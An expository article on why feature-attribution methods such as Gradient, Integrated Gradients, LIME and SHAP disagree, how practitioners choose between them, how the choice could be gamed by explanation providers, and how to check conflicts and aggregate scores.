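# Resolving conflicting feature attributions: practitioner judgment, aggregation and consensus training

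## What it means for feature attributions to conflict

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, meant to show how much each feature contributed to one prediction by a machine-learning model. The features might be an applicant's income, age and existing debts in a model that estimates credit risk, words in one that sorts news stories by topic, or pixels or patches of pixels in one that recognises objects in photographs. An *explainer* is any method that produces such a list. The best-known explainers are *local*, meaning that each list explains a single prediction rather than the model's general behaviour, and *post hoc*, meaning that an analyst applies them after training, without changing the model.

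Researchers have proposed dozens of explainers, and two of them, applied to the same prediction of the same model, often return different lists. One may put income first where the other puts age, or give income a positive score where the other gives it a negative one. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem and made the first broad measurement of it in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. It is hard, and sometimes impossible, to tell which of two conflicting lists is right without first knowing what each one measures.

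### Six explainers

Here f is the model, x is the input, xᵢ is the value of feature i and φᵢ is its score. The simplest explainer, Gradient, scores feature i by the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at the input, which is how fast the output rises as the feature increases a little. Researchers working on images often call this method saliency. Gradient×Input multiplies the derivative by the feature's value, so φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many copies of the input, each with random noise added.

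Integrated Gradients needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information and is often all zeros. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance the feature travels:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores then add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which introduces a new explainer for tabular data, uses 50 points for the older method.

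LIME and SHAP can work without derivatives, by querying the model. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) generates altered copies of the input x, records the model's output on each, fits a linear model to those outputs with the most weight on the copies nearest to x, and reports the coefficients. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. A feature's score is the change in output when it is added to the input, averaged over every order in which the features could be added one at a time. KernelSHAP, the version that works with any model, estimates these averages with a weighted linear regression similar to LIME's.

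SHAP leaves open what it means for a feature to be absent. An analyst can replace an absent feature with values from a reference set, or with values that are likely given the features present. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, point out that the two choices give the same Shapley values only when the features are statistically independent. Two programs called SHAP can therefore produce conflicting attributions.

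### A function with nothing hidden

It would be natural to suppose that conflicts arise because models are opaque, and that they would vanish if we could see inside. A function small enough to work out by hand shows otherwise. Let

f(x) = x₁²x₂ + 2.5x₃

and explain its value at x = (1, 3, 1), with the all-zero input as baseline. The output is 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, and the output at the baseline is 0.

The three partial derivatives are 2x₁x₂, x₁² and 2.5. At x they equal 6, 1 and 2.5, which are the Gradient scores. Multiplying them by the input values 1, 3 and 1 gives the Gradient×Input scores. For Integrated Gradients, the point a fraction α of the way along the line is (α, 3α, α). The first derivative there is 6α², which averages 2 over the line. The second is α², which averages 1/3, and multiplying by x₂ = 3 gives 1. The third stays at 2.5.

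| Explainer | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6 | 1 | 2.5 | x₁, x₃, x₂ |
| Gradient×Input | 6 | 3 | 2.5 | x₁, x₂, x₃ |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | x₃, x₁, x₂ |

That makes three explainers and three orders, for a function about which there is nothing left to discover. There is no sampling error here and no bug. Each list is correct by its own definition. A small change in x₁ really does move the output six times as fast as an equal change in x₂, and the Integrated Gradients scores really do add up to 5.5, the whole distance from the baseline. (The Gradient×Input scores add up to 11.5.)

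Part of the conflict comes only from the choice of units. A gradient is a rate per unit of the feature, so the ranking of features by gradient depends on the units used to record them. Recording x₂ in tens changes its value to 0.3 and its gradient to 10, the highest of the three, but leaves its Gradient×Input score at 3.

The rest of the conflict comes from the product x₁²x₂, which contributes 3 units of output and vanishes if either feature is set to zero. Setting x₁, x₂ and x₃ to zero one at a time lowers f by 3, 3 and 2.5. Integrated Gradients divides the product's 3 units two to one in favor of x₁, because x₁ is squared. The Shapley value with the same baseline divides them equally, giving attributions of (1.5, 1.5, 2.5). Both methods rank x₃ first, although setting it to zero lowers f the least. I know of no fact about f that would settle how to divide the 3 units, and it seems that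 none could exist.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of explainer. If 3 is an ordinary value for x₂, we might use (0, 3, 0) as the baseline. Integrated Gradients now gives (3, 0, 2.5), which ranks x₁ first and gives x₂ a score of zero. The formula gives zero to any feature whose value equals its baseline, whatever the feature's role in the model. For example, black pixels always score zero when the baseline is a black image.

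Sarpong and Commey conclude from cases like this that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, and amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That seems right if nobody has said what the scores are for, but a stated purpose can give the question a definite answer. For example, someone who wants to know which single feature would lower the output most if it were set to zero can run the model three times and find that x₁ and x₂ tie. None of the three lists in the table shows that tie.

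### Measuring how far two lists agree

Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists what they count as a disagreement and turned the answers into six agreement metrics. An agreement metric is a number for how alike two attributions are, and it carries no information about whether either is right. Four of the six look only at the top k features of each list, by absolute size of score:

- Feature agreement is the number of features that appear in both top-k sets, divided by k.
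- Rank agreement counts only those shared features that hold the same position in both lists, again divided by k.
- Sign agreement counts the shared features whose scores have the same sign in both lists.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

The other two apply to any set of n features that the user cares about, which may be all of them:

- Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)) when there are no ties, where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones.
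- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of features that both lists put in the same order.

The size of the scores matters only for ranking the features. A LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are in different units, so comparing them directly would mean little.

The metrics for the three-feature function, with k = 2, are below. All the scores are positive, so sign agreement equals feature agreement and signed rank agreement equals rank agreement.

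| Metric | Gradient and Gradient×Input | Gradient and Integrated Gradients | Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Gradient and Integrated Gradients both rank x₁ and x₃ as the top two features, but in opposite order. They therefore agree perfectly if the metric compares only which features are in the top two, and not at all if it also requires each feature to have the same rank.

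Chance levels also differ, which makes raw values easy to misread. If two explainers ordered d features at random, their feature agreement would average k/d and their rank agreement 1/d. With 7 features and k = 5, random lists average a feature agreement of 0.71, and no two lists can score below 0.6. Rank agreement, by contrast, can understate similarity. If two lists of five features are identical and a new feature is inserted at the top of one, pushing the last feature out, the lists still share four of their five features, but their rank agreement falls to zero.

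### The benchmark of Krishna and colleagues

The benchmark covers four datasets. COMPAS holds seven features on each of 4,937 criminal defendants, whom the model classifies as at high or low risk of reoffending. German Credit holds twenty features on each of 1,000 loan applicants. AG News contains 127,600 news sentences in four topics. PASCAL VOC 2012 supplies 1,449 pictures, with outlines of the objects in each. The team trained logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees on the tabular data, and a recurrent network (an LSTM) on the news. For the pictures, they used ResNet-18, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. The abstract of the 2022 preprint gives the number of models as eight, but the journal version (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives six, which matches the types of model in the text.

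They applied all six explainers wherever the model allowed it. Tree models have no useful gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP were available for them. Several explainers rely on random samples, and too few samples would produce trivial conflicts. They increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much, using, for example, 3,000 for LIME on the tabular data and 1,500 for SmoothGrad. COMPAS has seven features, so KernelSHAP could evaluate all 128 combinations and return exact Shapley values. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement they found.

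On COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants when the model was the neural network. Among the gradient methods, Gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but each method disagreed strongly with both methods in the other pair. This held for all the metrics and for both models that have gradients.

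The formulas explain much of the split. In a logistic regression with weights wᵢ, Gradient and SmoothGrad both order the features by wᵢ, while Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both order them by wᵢxᵢ. The two orders can differ considerably when the inputs vary widely across features. So even a simple model can produce the conflict, and strong agreement within either pair may only mean that the two formulas are nearly the same. The three-feature function separates Gradient×Input from Integrated Gradients, but only because x₁²x₂ is curved.

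Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest the larger number of features as one possible reason. Some of the drop in rank agreement is due to chance agreement falling from 1/7 to 1/20. They also found at least as much disagreement for the neural network as for logistic regression, and suggest that disagreement may grow with model complexity. Two types of model are too few to establish a trend, but one would expect this one because explainers can differ in more ways on a curved function.

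AG News sentences average about 44 words, and the team set k to 11, a quarter of that. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers, meaning that fewer than one in ten positions matched between their lists. Chance would give about 0.02, so the lists were not quite unrelated. Feature agreement is a looser measure and reached 0.61 for Gradient and Gradient×Input. LIME's rank correlation with the other explainers ranged from 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's from 0.2 to 0.4.

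The images produced both extremes of agreement. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of a picture, or superpixels, taken from the object outlines in the dataset. The two explainers had a rank correlation of 0.90, a feature agreement of 0.95 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. The gradient methods scored individual pixels, and Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, about what two random orders would give. Krishna and colleagues take this as a sign that disagreement depends on how finely one divides the image. They may be right, but their comparison also changes how similar the paired explainers are. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to the outputs on masked copies of a picture, whereas Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad take different approaches. A cleaner test would run the same pair of explainers at both levels of detail.

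### Measurements from 2026

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a newer model, comparing five explainers on a language model that assigns medical abstracts to disease categories. The team took the 20 highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words) from each explainer and computed the Jaccard index, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 0.27, which for sets of equal size corresponds to a feature agreement of about 0.43. Individual pairs ranged from 0.04 to 0.53. The comparison used only five abstracts, one per category, which the team had picked for their unambiguous vocabulary. The paper also found that explainers agree more in categories where the model is more accurate, but that finding needs a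 larger sample before anyone relies on it.

*Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) reports the same split between gradient methods in networks that predict young people's cognitive test scores from brain scans. The sizes of the Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input scores correlated at 0.96 or higher in every configuration the researchers examined. Plain Gradient had almost no correlation or a slightly negative one with both, reaching −0.35 with Integrated Gradients in one case. The researchers interpret the high correlation as consistency between two related formulas, not as evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model.

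*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME in credit scoring by their overall feature rankings across 100 applicants. The two methods shared 8 of their top 10 features, but the order of those eight had a Kendall correlation of only 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with so few features. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. An applicant who asked for the main reason behind a decision could therefore get a different answer from each method, even though their feature agreement is high.

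Explainers sometimes agree closely. *A multi-method explainable AI for analyzing hybrid SARIMAX-GRU temperature forecasting* examines a model that predicts temperatures in data centres. One of the explainers it uses, permutation importance, measures how much a model's error grows when a feature's values are shuffled. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance had rank correlations of 0.88 to 1.00 with one another, while LIME's correlations with them ranged from 0.44 to 0.71. Disagreement is common, but its extent varies a good deal with the task and the pair of explainers.

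A single explainer can also produce conflicting attributions when its settings change. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) used a network that detects floods in radar images. Their explainer replaces one patch of the image at a time and records how much the predicted probability of flooding changes. They varied the size and shape of the patches and what replaced the original pixels: the lowest value in the channel, a class average, a patch from elsewhere, or the same pixels in shuffled order. Some of the resulting maps contradicted each other. In radar data, a replacement value can have a physical meaning, so filling a patch with a constant may add something to the scene as well as remove something.

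### Faithfulness and stability

Agreement metrics compare lists with each other rather than with the model. Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects how the model behaves on a given input. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing a person finds the explanation.

Testing faithfulness directly means comparing the scores with the true contributions of the features. Krishna and colleagues note that these are typically unavailable in real applications, where people use explainers because the model is too complex to read or because its owner keeps it secret. Researchers can build artificial datasets in which they know which features determine the answer, but a model trained on such data may still rely on other features, and the explanation has to describe the model. Another approach is to delete the features with the highest scores, retrain and measure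 how much accuracy falls. That requires access to the training process, and the retrained model is not the one that needs explaining. Even without these practical obstacles, the true contributions could remain unsettled, as in the example of x₁²x₂, where knowing the function completely did not determine how to divide the 3 units between the features.

Measures of faithfulness therefore use a substitute for the truth. They change the input, observe how the output moves, and check whether the scores predicted the movement. Infidelity is the mean squared error of that prediction:

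Infidelity = E[(Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I is a random perturbation vector that gives the amount by which each feature falls, and E is the average over many such perturbations. A lower value is better. The product Iᵀφ suits scores that are rates, such as Gradient. When the scores are contributions to the output, as with Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients or SHAP, the predicted drop is the sum of the scores of the features set to their baseline values.

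Suppose the perturbation sets one feature of the three-feature function, chosen uniformly at random, to zero. The true drops in the function's output are 3, 3 and 2.5 for the three features. Gradient×Input predicts drops of 6, 3 and 2.5, so its infidelity is (9 + 0 + 0)/3 = 3. Gradient makes the same predictions in other units, so it has the same infidelity, even though it ranks the features differently. Integrated Gradients predicts drops of 2, 1 and 2.5, so its infidelity is (1 + 4 + 0)/3 ≈ 1.67.

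Integrated Gradients does better here, but the choice of perturbation partly determines which method wins. If all three features go to zero together, Integrated Gradients predicts the drop of 5.5 exactly, while Gradient×Input predicts 11.5. If x₁ falls by only one per cent, the output drops by 0.0597. The gradient is then closer, predicting 0.06, while one per cent of the Integrated Gradients score is 0.02.

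Faithfulness correlation drops the demand that the scores predict the size of the change and keeps only the demand that they rise and fall with it. One draws many random subsets S of a fixed number of features, sets each subset to the baseline, and computes the correlation across subsets:

Faithfulness correlation = corr(Σᵢ∈S φᵢ, f(x) − f(x with S at the baseline))

Scores on this measure go up to 1, and higher is better. On the three-feature function, with subsets of one feature, Gradient×Input scores 0.61 and Integrated Gradients scores −0.76. Integrated Gradients gives its highest attribution to the feature whose removal changes the output least. Infidelity favoured Integrated Gradients on the same three removals. Faithfulness measures also disagree beyond toy functions. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explainers for document-reading models, found two measures whose rankings had no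 correlation with those of the others.

Stability, which some papers call robustness, is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A common way to measure it is to search a small neighbourhood of radius r around x for the point z where the attribution differs most:

Largest change = max over ‖z − x‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(z) − φ(x)‖

A smaller value means a more stable explanation. Some versions divide by ‖z − x‖ so that distant points do not dominate. Moving x₁ from 1 to 1.1 in the three-feature function shifts the Gradient scores by a distance of 0.64 and the Integrated Gradients scores by 0.47. But Gradient's scores are larger. Relative to the length of each score vector, the shifts are 10 per cent for Gradient and 14 per cent for Integrated Gradients, so Gradient is more stable by this measure. Stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness. An explainer that returned the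 same scores for every input would be perfectly stable but worthless, and if the model's behaviour changes sharply near x, a faithful explanation has to change too.

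## How practitioners choose between conflicting attributions

Krishna and colleagues developed their agreement metrics from interviews with 25 data scientists, which also give some idea of how often conflicts come up at work. Of the 25, 22 (88 per cent) said they almost always use more than one explainer, and 21 (84 per cent) said they often meet disagreement. All but one (96 per cent) said they do not compare raw scores across methods. That is sound practice, but it does not settle what to do when the rankings or the signs conflict.

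### The online study

To find out, the team ran a separate online study. The 2022 preprint reports 25 participants in its body but 24 in its introduction. The body of the 2024 journal version also reports 25: 13 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and 12 data scientists and engineers from three American companies in technology and finance. Twelve of the 25 participants had also taken part in the interviews.

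Each participant worked through five prompts. Each prompt showed bar charts from two of the six explainers, both scoring all seven COMPAS features for the same defendant. The team told participants to assume that the neural network had correctly rated the defendant as high risk, and gave them a short description of each explainer and a link to its paper. Participants first judged how much the two charts agreed. Unless they saw complete agreement, they then said which chart they would rely on, or answered "it depends", and gave a reason.

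The study used 15 prompts, one for each pair of explainers, and the team picked defendants on whom the two explainers disagreed strongly. (An appendix to the preprint describes picking the defendant with the highest rank correlation, which would have the opposite effect and is presumably a slip.) In 68 per cent of responses, participants thought the charts mostly or completely disagreed.

Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements they saw that involved it, and Gradient×Input in 7.0 per cent of those that involved it. They answered "it depends" in 38 per cent of cases, so an explainer of average popularity would have been chosen about 31 per cent of the time, about half as often as KernelSHAP. Each explainer appeared in roughly 40 responses, so the Gradient×Input figure represents about three choices. The journal version repeats both percentages and adds that the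 preference for KernelSHAP was stronger in industry (80 per cent) than in academia (60 per cent).

The reasons fell into three main groups, again with the same shares in both versions. In 33 per cent of cases, participants thought one method was better in itself, because of its theory or its more recent paper. In 32 per cent, one chart fitted their intuition better. In 23 per cent, they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Participants from industry cited theory more often than academics did (42 per cent against 25) and intuition less often (26 against 40). The breakdown for the third reason, 26 per cent in industry and 7.5 per cent in academia, is hard to reconcile with the total, because those figures average 23 only if industry participants gave more than four fifths of the answers.

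### How good the reasons were

Few of these reasons bear on the particular prediction, though none is silly. For example, 86 per cent of the reasons participants gave for choosing Integrated Gradients amounted to its having the better paper. That paper proves useful properties, including completeness. But Shapley values with the same baseline are also complete, and the two methods divide the product's 3 units differently on the three-feature function. Practitioners can therefore use theory to rule out a method that lacks a property they need, but not to choose between two methods that both have it.

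Participants also called gradient explanations unstable. Stability depends on the model and the input, so it needs checking in each case. On the three-feature function, Gradient was slightly more stable than Integrated Gradients relative to the size of its scores.

The argument that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data has some merit. COMPAS records sex, race and the degree of the charge as categories, and a derivative with respect to a category describes a small change that no defendant could undergo. LIME and SHAP can swap one category for another. Participants seldom gave this reason, though. Many said only that people use LIME and SHAP for tables, and choosing methods for that reason keeps them popular. Of the 19 participants who answered questions about their own work, nine preferred both LIME and SHAP and three preferred LIME alone. Some of them cited good documentation and standard software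 packages.

Some of the better answers came from people who declined to choose. A few wanted to see the feature values and the model's prediction first, and others would have asked a domain expert. One said the choice depended on whether they wanted a comparison with a baseline individual or an account of the model's immediate local behaviour. Integrated Gradients provides the first and Gradient the second, so this participant was right to decide on the purpose before choosing a method.

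Krishna and colleagues could not score any choice as right or wrong, because nobody knows the true contributions of the seven features in that neural network. The study therefore shows that people choose for reasons unrelated to the model being explained, but not that they choose badly. Those who preferred KernelSHAP at least got exact Shapley values. The paper's abstract concludes that practitioners *may* be relying on misleading explanations, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

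### Where the 86 per cent comes from

An often-quoted result of the study is that 86 per cent of practitioners either fall back on arbitrary rules or do not know how to resolve a conflict. The number of people behind it is small. Of the 25 participants, 20 had used explainers in their work, and 19 of those answered questions about it. Fourteen of the 19 said that they ran into disagreements. (Three of the other five said that they had not really paid attention to the issue.) The team then sorted the 14 people's accounts of how they resolve disagreements:

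| Response | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Personal heuristics, such as a favourite method or ease of use | 7 | 50% |
| No stated way to decide | 5 | 36% |
| Measuring faithfulness | 2 | 14% |

The 86 per cent combines the first two rows, or 12 of the 14 people. Even a random sample of 14 practitioners would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 60 to 96 per cent, and this sample was not random, because the team recruited through the mailing lists of groups that work on explainable machine learning. People on those lists may have better methods than most, which would make 86 per cent an underestimate, but that is a guess. The people in the middle row described no procedure in their free-text answers, but they may still have one.

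Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) would side with the two people in the last row. In *Why do explanations fail?*, a typology of the ways explanations go wrong, they argue that faithfulness should be assessed first, partly because developers can do this without involving users. They also point out that assessing faithfulness does not make conflicts disappear, because LIME and SHAP rest on different assumptions and two explanations can both be faithful and still contradict each other. Faced with such a contradiction, some users lose trust in the whole system and others choose by popularity.

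### Choosing by intuition

Choosing the attribution that looks right is a more serious problem than choosing the most popular method, because it makes the result depend on what the person already believed. One academic participant relied on KernelSHAP because it matched their guess about which features mattered, but added that the guess was not necessarily true. Others expected the number of prior convictions and time in jail to matter, and trusted the charts that showed this.

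There is a reasonable case for using prior knowledge to choose between attributions. An accurate model has probably picked up some of the relationships that experts know about, so a list that puts an absurd feature first is more likely to be an artefact. A developer may also know something about the model itself, for instance that a feature was never in the training data.

An unexpected list can result from a faulty explanation or an unusual model, and practitioners can't tell which by intuition. Suppose someone audits 100 models, 90 of which rely on prior convictions and 10 on race. One explainer is always faithful, and the other always puts prior convictions first. The two agree on the 90 models and conflict on the other 10, where an auditor who expects prior convictions to matter will always pick the wrong list. This auditor accepts correct explanations for 90 of the 100 models, but only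 those on which the explainers agree. Intuition would do much better if the second explainer instead made random errors on all 100 models. An auditor who has only the two lists does not know which of these situations they are in.

One participant in the study noticed that Gradient×Input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data. The chart may have been misleading, since Gradient×Input gives a score of zero to any feature whose recorded value is zero, but it may equally have been the most important chart in the study. An analyst with access to the model could have checked whether it responded to race for that defendant by changing the recorded race and running the model again, but someone who had discarded the chart as implausible would have had no reason to do so. The test would not settle how much credit race deserves.

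Experts face this problem too. In *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022) worked with neural networks that use click records to predict whether a student will pass an online or partly online course. The networks had 110 features, such as how regularly a student works and how far ahead of schedule the student is. LIME and SHAP disagreed about which features were important in each of the nine courses. The team then interviewed 26 science and engineering professors, asking which features they thought separated passing from failing students and which explanation they trusted most. The professors were not told which method had produced each explanation.

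The professors showed no consistent preference between LIME and SHAP, and they often chose a "confounder" explanation that the team had offered alongside theirs. Yet over 85 per cent of the professors could turn the explanations into concrete changes to a course, so being able to act on an explanation evidently does not show that someone can recognise a faithful one.

When the method names were hidden, participants favored no single method, whereas participants in the earlier study, who could see the names, strongly preferred KernelSHAP. The name may explain much of that preference, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this, including the people, the models and the number of explainers. An experiment that showed the same charts with and without names would be easy to run and could test it.

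Swamy and colleagues treat expert opinion as the closest available approximation to the truth, but the professors' expertise is in why students fail. An explanation has to describe why the *network* predicted failure, and the network may have used something else. Even if the professors had all agreed, they would have shown only which explanation was plausible. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) presents the same interview result again, so it does not count as a second study.

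Researchers also test new explainers by whether their attributions fit users' expectations. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) introduces FeatureSHAP, which scores parts of the input to a model that writes or summarises code. In a survey, 37 practitioners each judged six of its attributions, partly by whether they matched the practitioners' own understanding. The survey did not compare explainers, so it provides little evidence about how practitioners resolve conflicts, but it shows how easily evaluators can treat agreement with the user as a sign of quality. The paper rightly treats faithfulness as separate from these ratings.

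### Choosing by convenience

So far the person choosing has wanted to understand the model. A bank that explains a refusal to a loan applicant may have other aims. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, set out how a provider of explanations could exploit disagreement without altering the model or the data:

- It can switch to another explainer.
- It can keep the explainer and change its settings, such as the number of altered copies LIME generates or the way an implementation of SHAP treats absent features.
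- If the explainer uses random samples, it can run it again until a convenient result appears.

The last of these could be very effective. If an embarrassing feature drops out of first place in one run in ten, a provider who makes 20 runs has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one list with a different feature at the top.

Their main illustration uses counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to the input that would reverse the decision. For one rejected applicant in an Australian credit dataset, an algorithm called SEDC changes only the entry for a bank account, DiCE changes only the entry for other investments, and the What-If Tool changes all 14 features, including sex. A bank could include any feature it liked in the explanation by switching between algorithms. A list of scores gives the bank less freedom because every feature appears on it, but a bank that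 reports only the top few reasons regains much of that freedom.

The practice is hard to detect because each of these explanations is technically correct, so a faithfulness test that they all pass will not reveal why the bank sent this one. Goethals and colleagues consider several possible motives, including hiding discrimination (often called fairwashing), avoiding blame and increasing profit. They also note that a choice of explanations does no harm, and may help, when provider and recipient want the same thing, as when data scientists debug their own company's model. They analyze what providers could do and do not document any who have done it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines how to define and detect such selection.

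### Checking a conflict before choosing

All these ways of choosing assume that the two lists are rival answers to one question. Often they aren't. Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for finding out, which comes from their analysis of the mathematics and not from watching practitioners:

1. Verify that both methods explain the same output of the model and divide the input into the same features.
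2. Compare their baselines and their value functions. A value function is the rule that fixes what the model's output would be if only some of the features were present.
3. Measure the approximation error of each method against a reference run with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks leave the conflict standing.

For the three-feature function, Integrated Gradients gives (2, 1, 2.5) with an all-zero baseline and (3, 0, 2.5) with the baseline (0, 3, 0). The second check explains this conflict. The two lists compare the input with different reference points, and the analyst has to decide which comparison is wanted. Gradient and Integrated Gradients also fail this check as a pair, because Gradient uses no baseline. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with an all-zero baseline pass every check, since they explain the same output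 over the same features from the same baseline, and both calculations are exact. The difference between their results, (2, 1, 2.5) and (1.5, 1.5, 2.5), is substantive because the two methods divide the product x₁²x₂ differently between its features.

The protocol sorts conflicts but does not choose between the methods, so a practitioner who reaches the fourth step still has to say what the scores are for. How strict the checks should be is also open to argument. Elsewhere in the survey, Sarpong and Commey hold that disagreement is informative only between methods that also share a path and a perturbation distribution. By that standard, the conflict between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value would not be informative, since one follows a straight line from the baseline and the other adds features one at a time. The shorter list of checks seems more useful, because methods that shared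 all these choices would hardly differ and would leave little disagreement to examine.

The first check is easy to fail without noticing. One explainer may explain the probability of a class while another explains the raw number from which the model computes that probability. Feature encoding can also cause trouble. In the credit comparison in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a yes-or-no column for whether the applicant owns a home ranks first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. Such columns usually come from splitting a single question about housing into one column per answer. Before treating the gap as a real disagreement, a practitioner would want to merge those columns, rank housing as a single feature under both methods and see how much of the gap remains.

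Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, describes a related problem. When a category such as occupation is split into several columns, LIME's standard version for tables varies those columns independently, so it can query the model on a person with two occupations or none. Patel avoided this by making each category a single feature.

### Run-to-run noise

The third check matters most for explainers that draw random samples, because two runs of the same explainer on the same prediction can conflict. Patel measured this disagreement using a random forest that predicts from 12 features in American census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Patel explained the model's predictions for 120 people several times, changing only the random seed between runs. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME.

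A correlation of 0.944 still allows a fair amount of movement in the rankings. With 12 features, it corresponds to a sum of squared rank differences of 16. This could happen if one feature moved up three places, pushing three others down by one, and two other pairs of neighbours swapped. Most of the movement was in the lower ranks. For the median person, the same three features ranked highest in both runs, under either method.

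LIME was noisier partly because it evaluated the model only 5,000 times for each explanation. KernelSHAP evaluated it 60,000 times, averaging 1,500 combinations of features over 40 reference people. Some explainers are deterministic. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, returned identical scores in ten runs on the same input. A provider gains nothing by rerunning a deterministic explainer with the same settings.

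Noise also limits how well two explainers can agree. Under Patel's settings, two methods that measured the same thing would correlate at about √(0.944 × 0.997) ≈ 0.97, by a standard correction for measurement error that applies only roughly to rankings. A correlation of 0.95 between single runs of LIME and KernelSHAP would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference. LIME's correlations of 0.44 to 0.71 with other explainers in the data-centre temperature model are much too low for noise of this size to explain. The noise will differ between tasks, so the protocol calls for measuring it each time.

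Researchers who don't measure how much an explainer's scores vary between identical runs can report effects that don't exist. In Patel's main experiment, the forest stayed the same, but each person's age was rounded to one of a few values before the forest received it. Patel tried six ways of rounding. LIME's score for age shifted every time, and a researcher without a control might have reported six effects. The typical shift exceeded the difference between two ordinary runs of LIME in only two of the six. KernelSHAP's shift was 2.4 to 59 times its own noise in all six. The smaller LIME effects may still be real, since Patel used the same random draws before and after the rounding, but a user who compared two single runs could not have detected them.

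The large KernelSHAP shifts illustrate the second check as well. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, rounding the ages in this way is exactly equivalent to explaining the original forest's prediction for a person of the rounded age, against reference people whose ages are also rounded. The input and the baseline have both changed, so the scores can differ without contradicting each other. The forest's predicted class changed for at most 5.8 per cent of people, so stable predictions do not guarantee that two sets of scores explain the same input against the same baseline.

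Patel fixed the settings, metrics and thresholds in a configuration file before seeing the final results. The same precaution would help against the habits described above. An analyst who commits to an explainer, a baseline and a number of samples before seeing any output can't drop a list because it looks wrong, and a bank that publishes those choices in advance can't search for a flattering list without departing from them. An applicant who receives a single explanation can't run the protocol, because the bank has the model and the settings. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item reporting checklist, which covers the baseline, value function, sample size and random seeds, would give an outside auditor with access to the model enough information to reproduce the list.

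## Averaging the scores of several methods

An analyst with several conflicting lists can also combine them into one aggregate explanation, most simply by averaging the scores. The idea comes from machine learning, where averaging several models' predictions often reduces error because their mistakes partly cancel. Rieger and Hansen (2019) applied it to explainers of image classifiers in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*.

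### From several lists to one

Explainers often report scores on different scales, and in a plain average the one with the largest numbers would dominate. Rieger and Hansen therefore divide each list by its sum, so that every list adds up to 1. Their first formula, AGG-Mean, then averages each feature's scores over the J explainers:

AGG-Meanᵢ = (1/J) Σⱼ φᵢ⁽ʲ⁾

where φᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the score that explainer j gives feature i. The second formula, AGG-Var, divides this average by the spread between methods:

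AGG-Varᵢ = AGG-Meanᵢ / (σᵢ + ε)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the J scores for feature i, and ε is a constant that keeps the divisor away from zero. A feature on which the explainers disagree loses importance relative to one on which they agree.

On the three-feature function, the lists from Gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients add up to 9.5, 11.5 and 5.5. After each list is divided by its total, AGG-Mean gives (0.51, 0.18, 0.31), and AGG-Var puts the features in the same order whatever the value of ε. All three explainers give x₃ a raw score of 2.5, but its normalised scores are 0.26, 0.22 and 0.45. Normalising therefore creates a disagreement about the only feature on which the lists agreed, and AGG-Var penalises x₃ for it.

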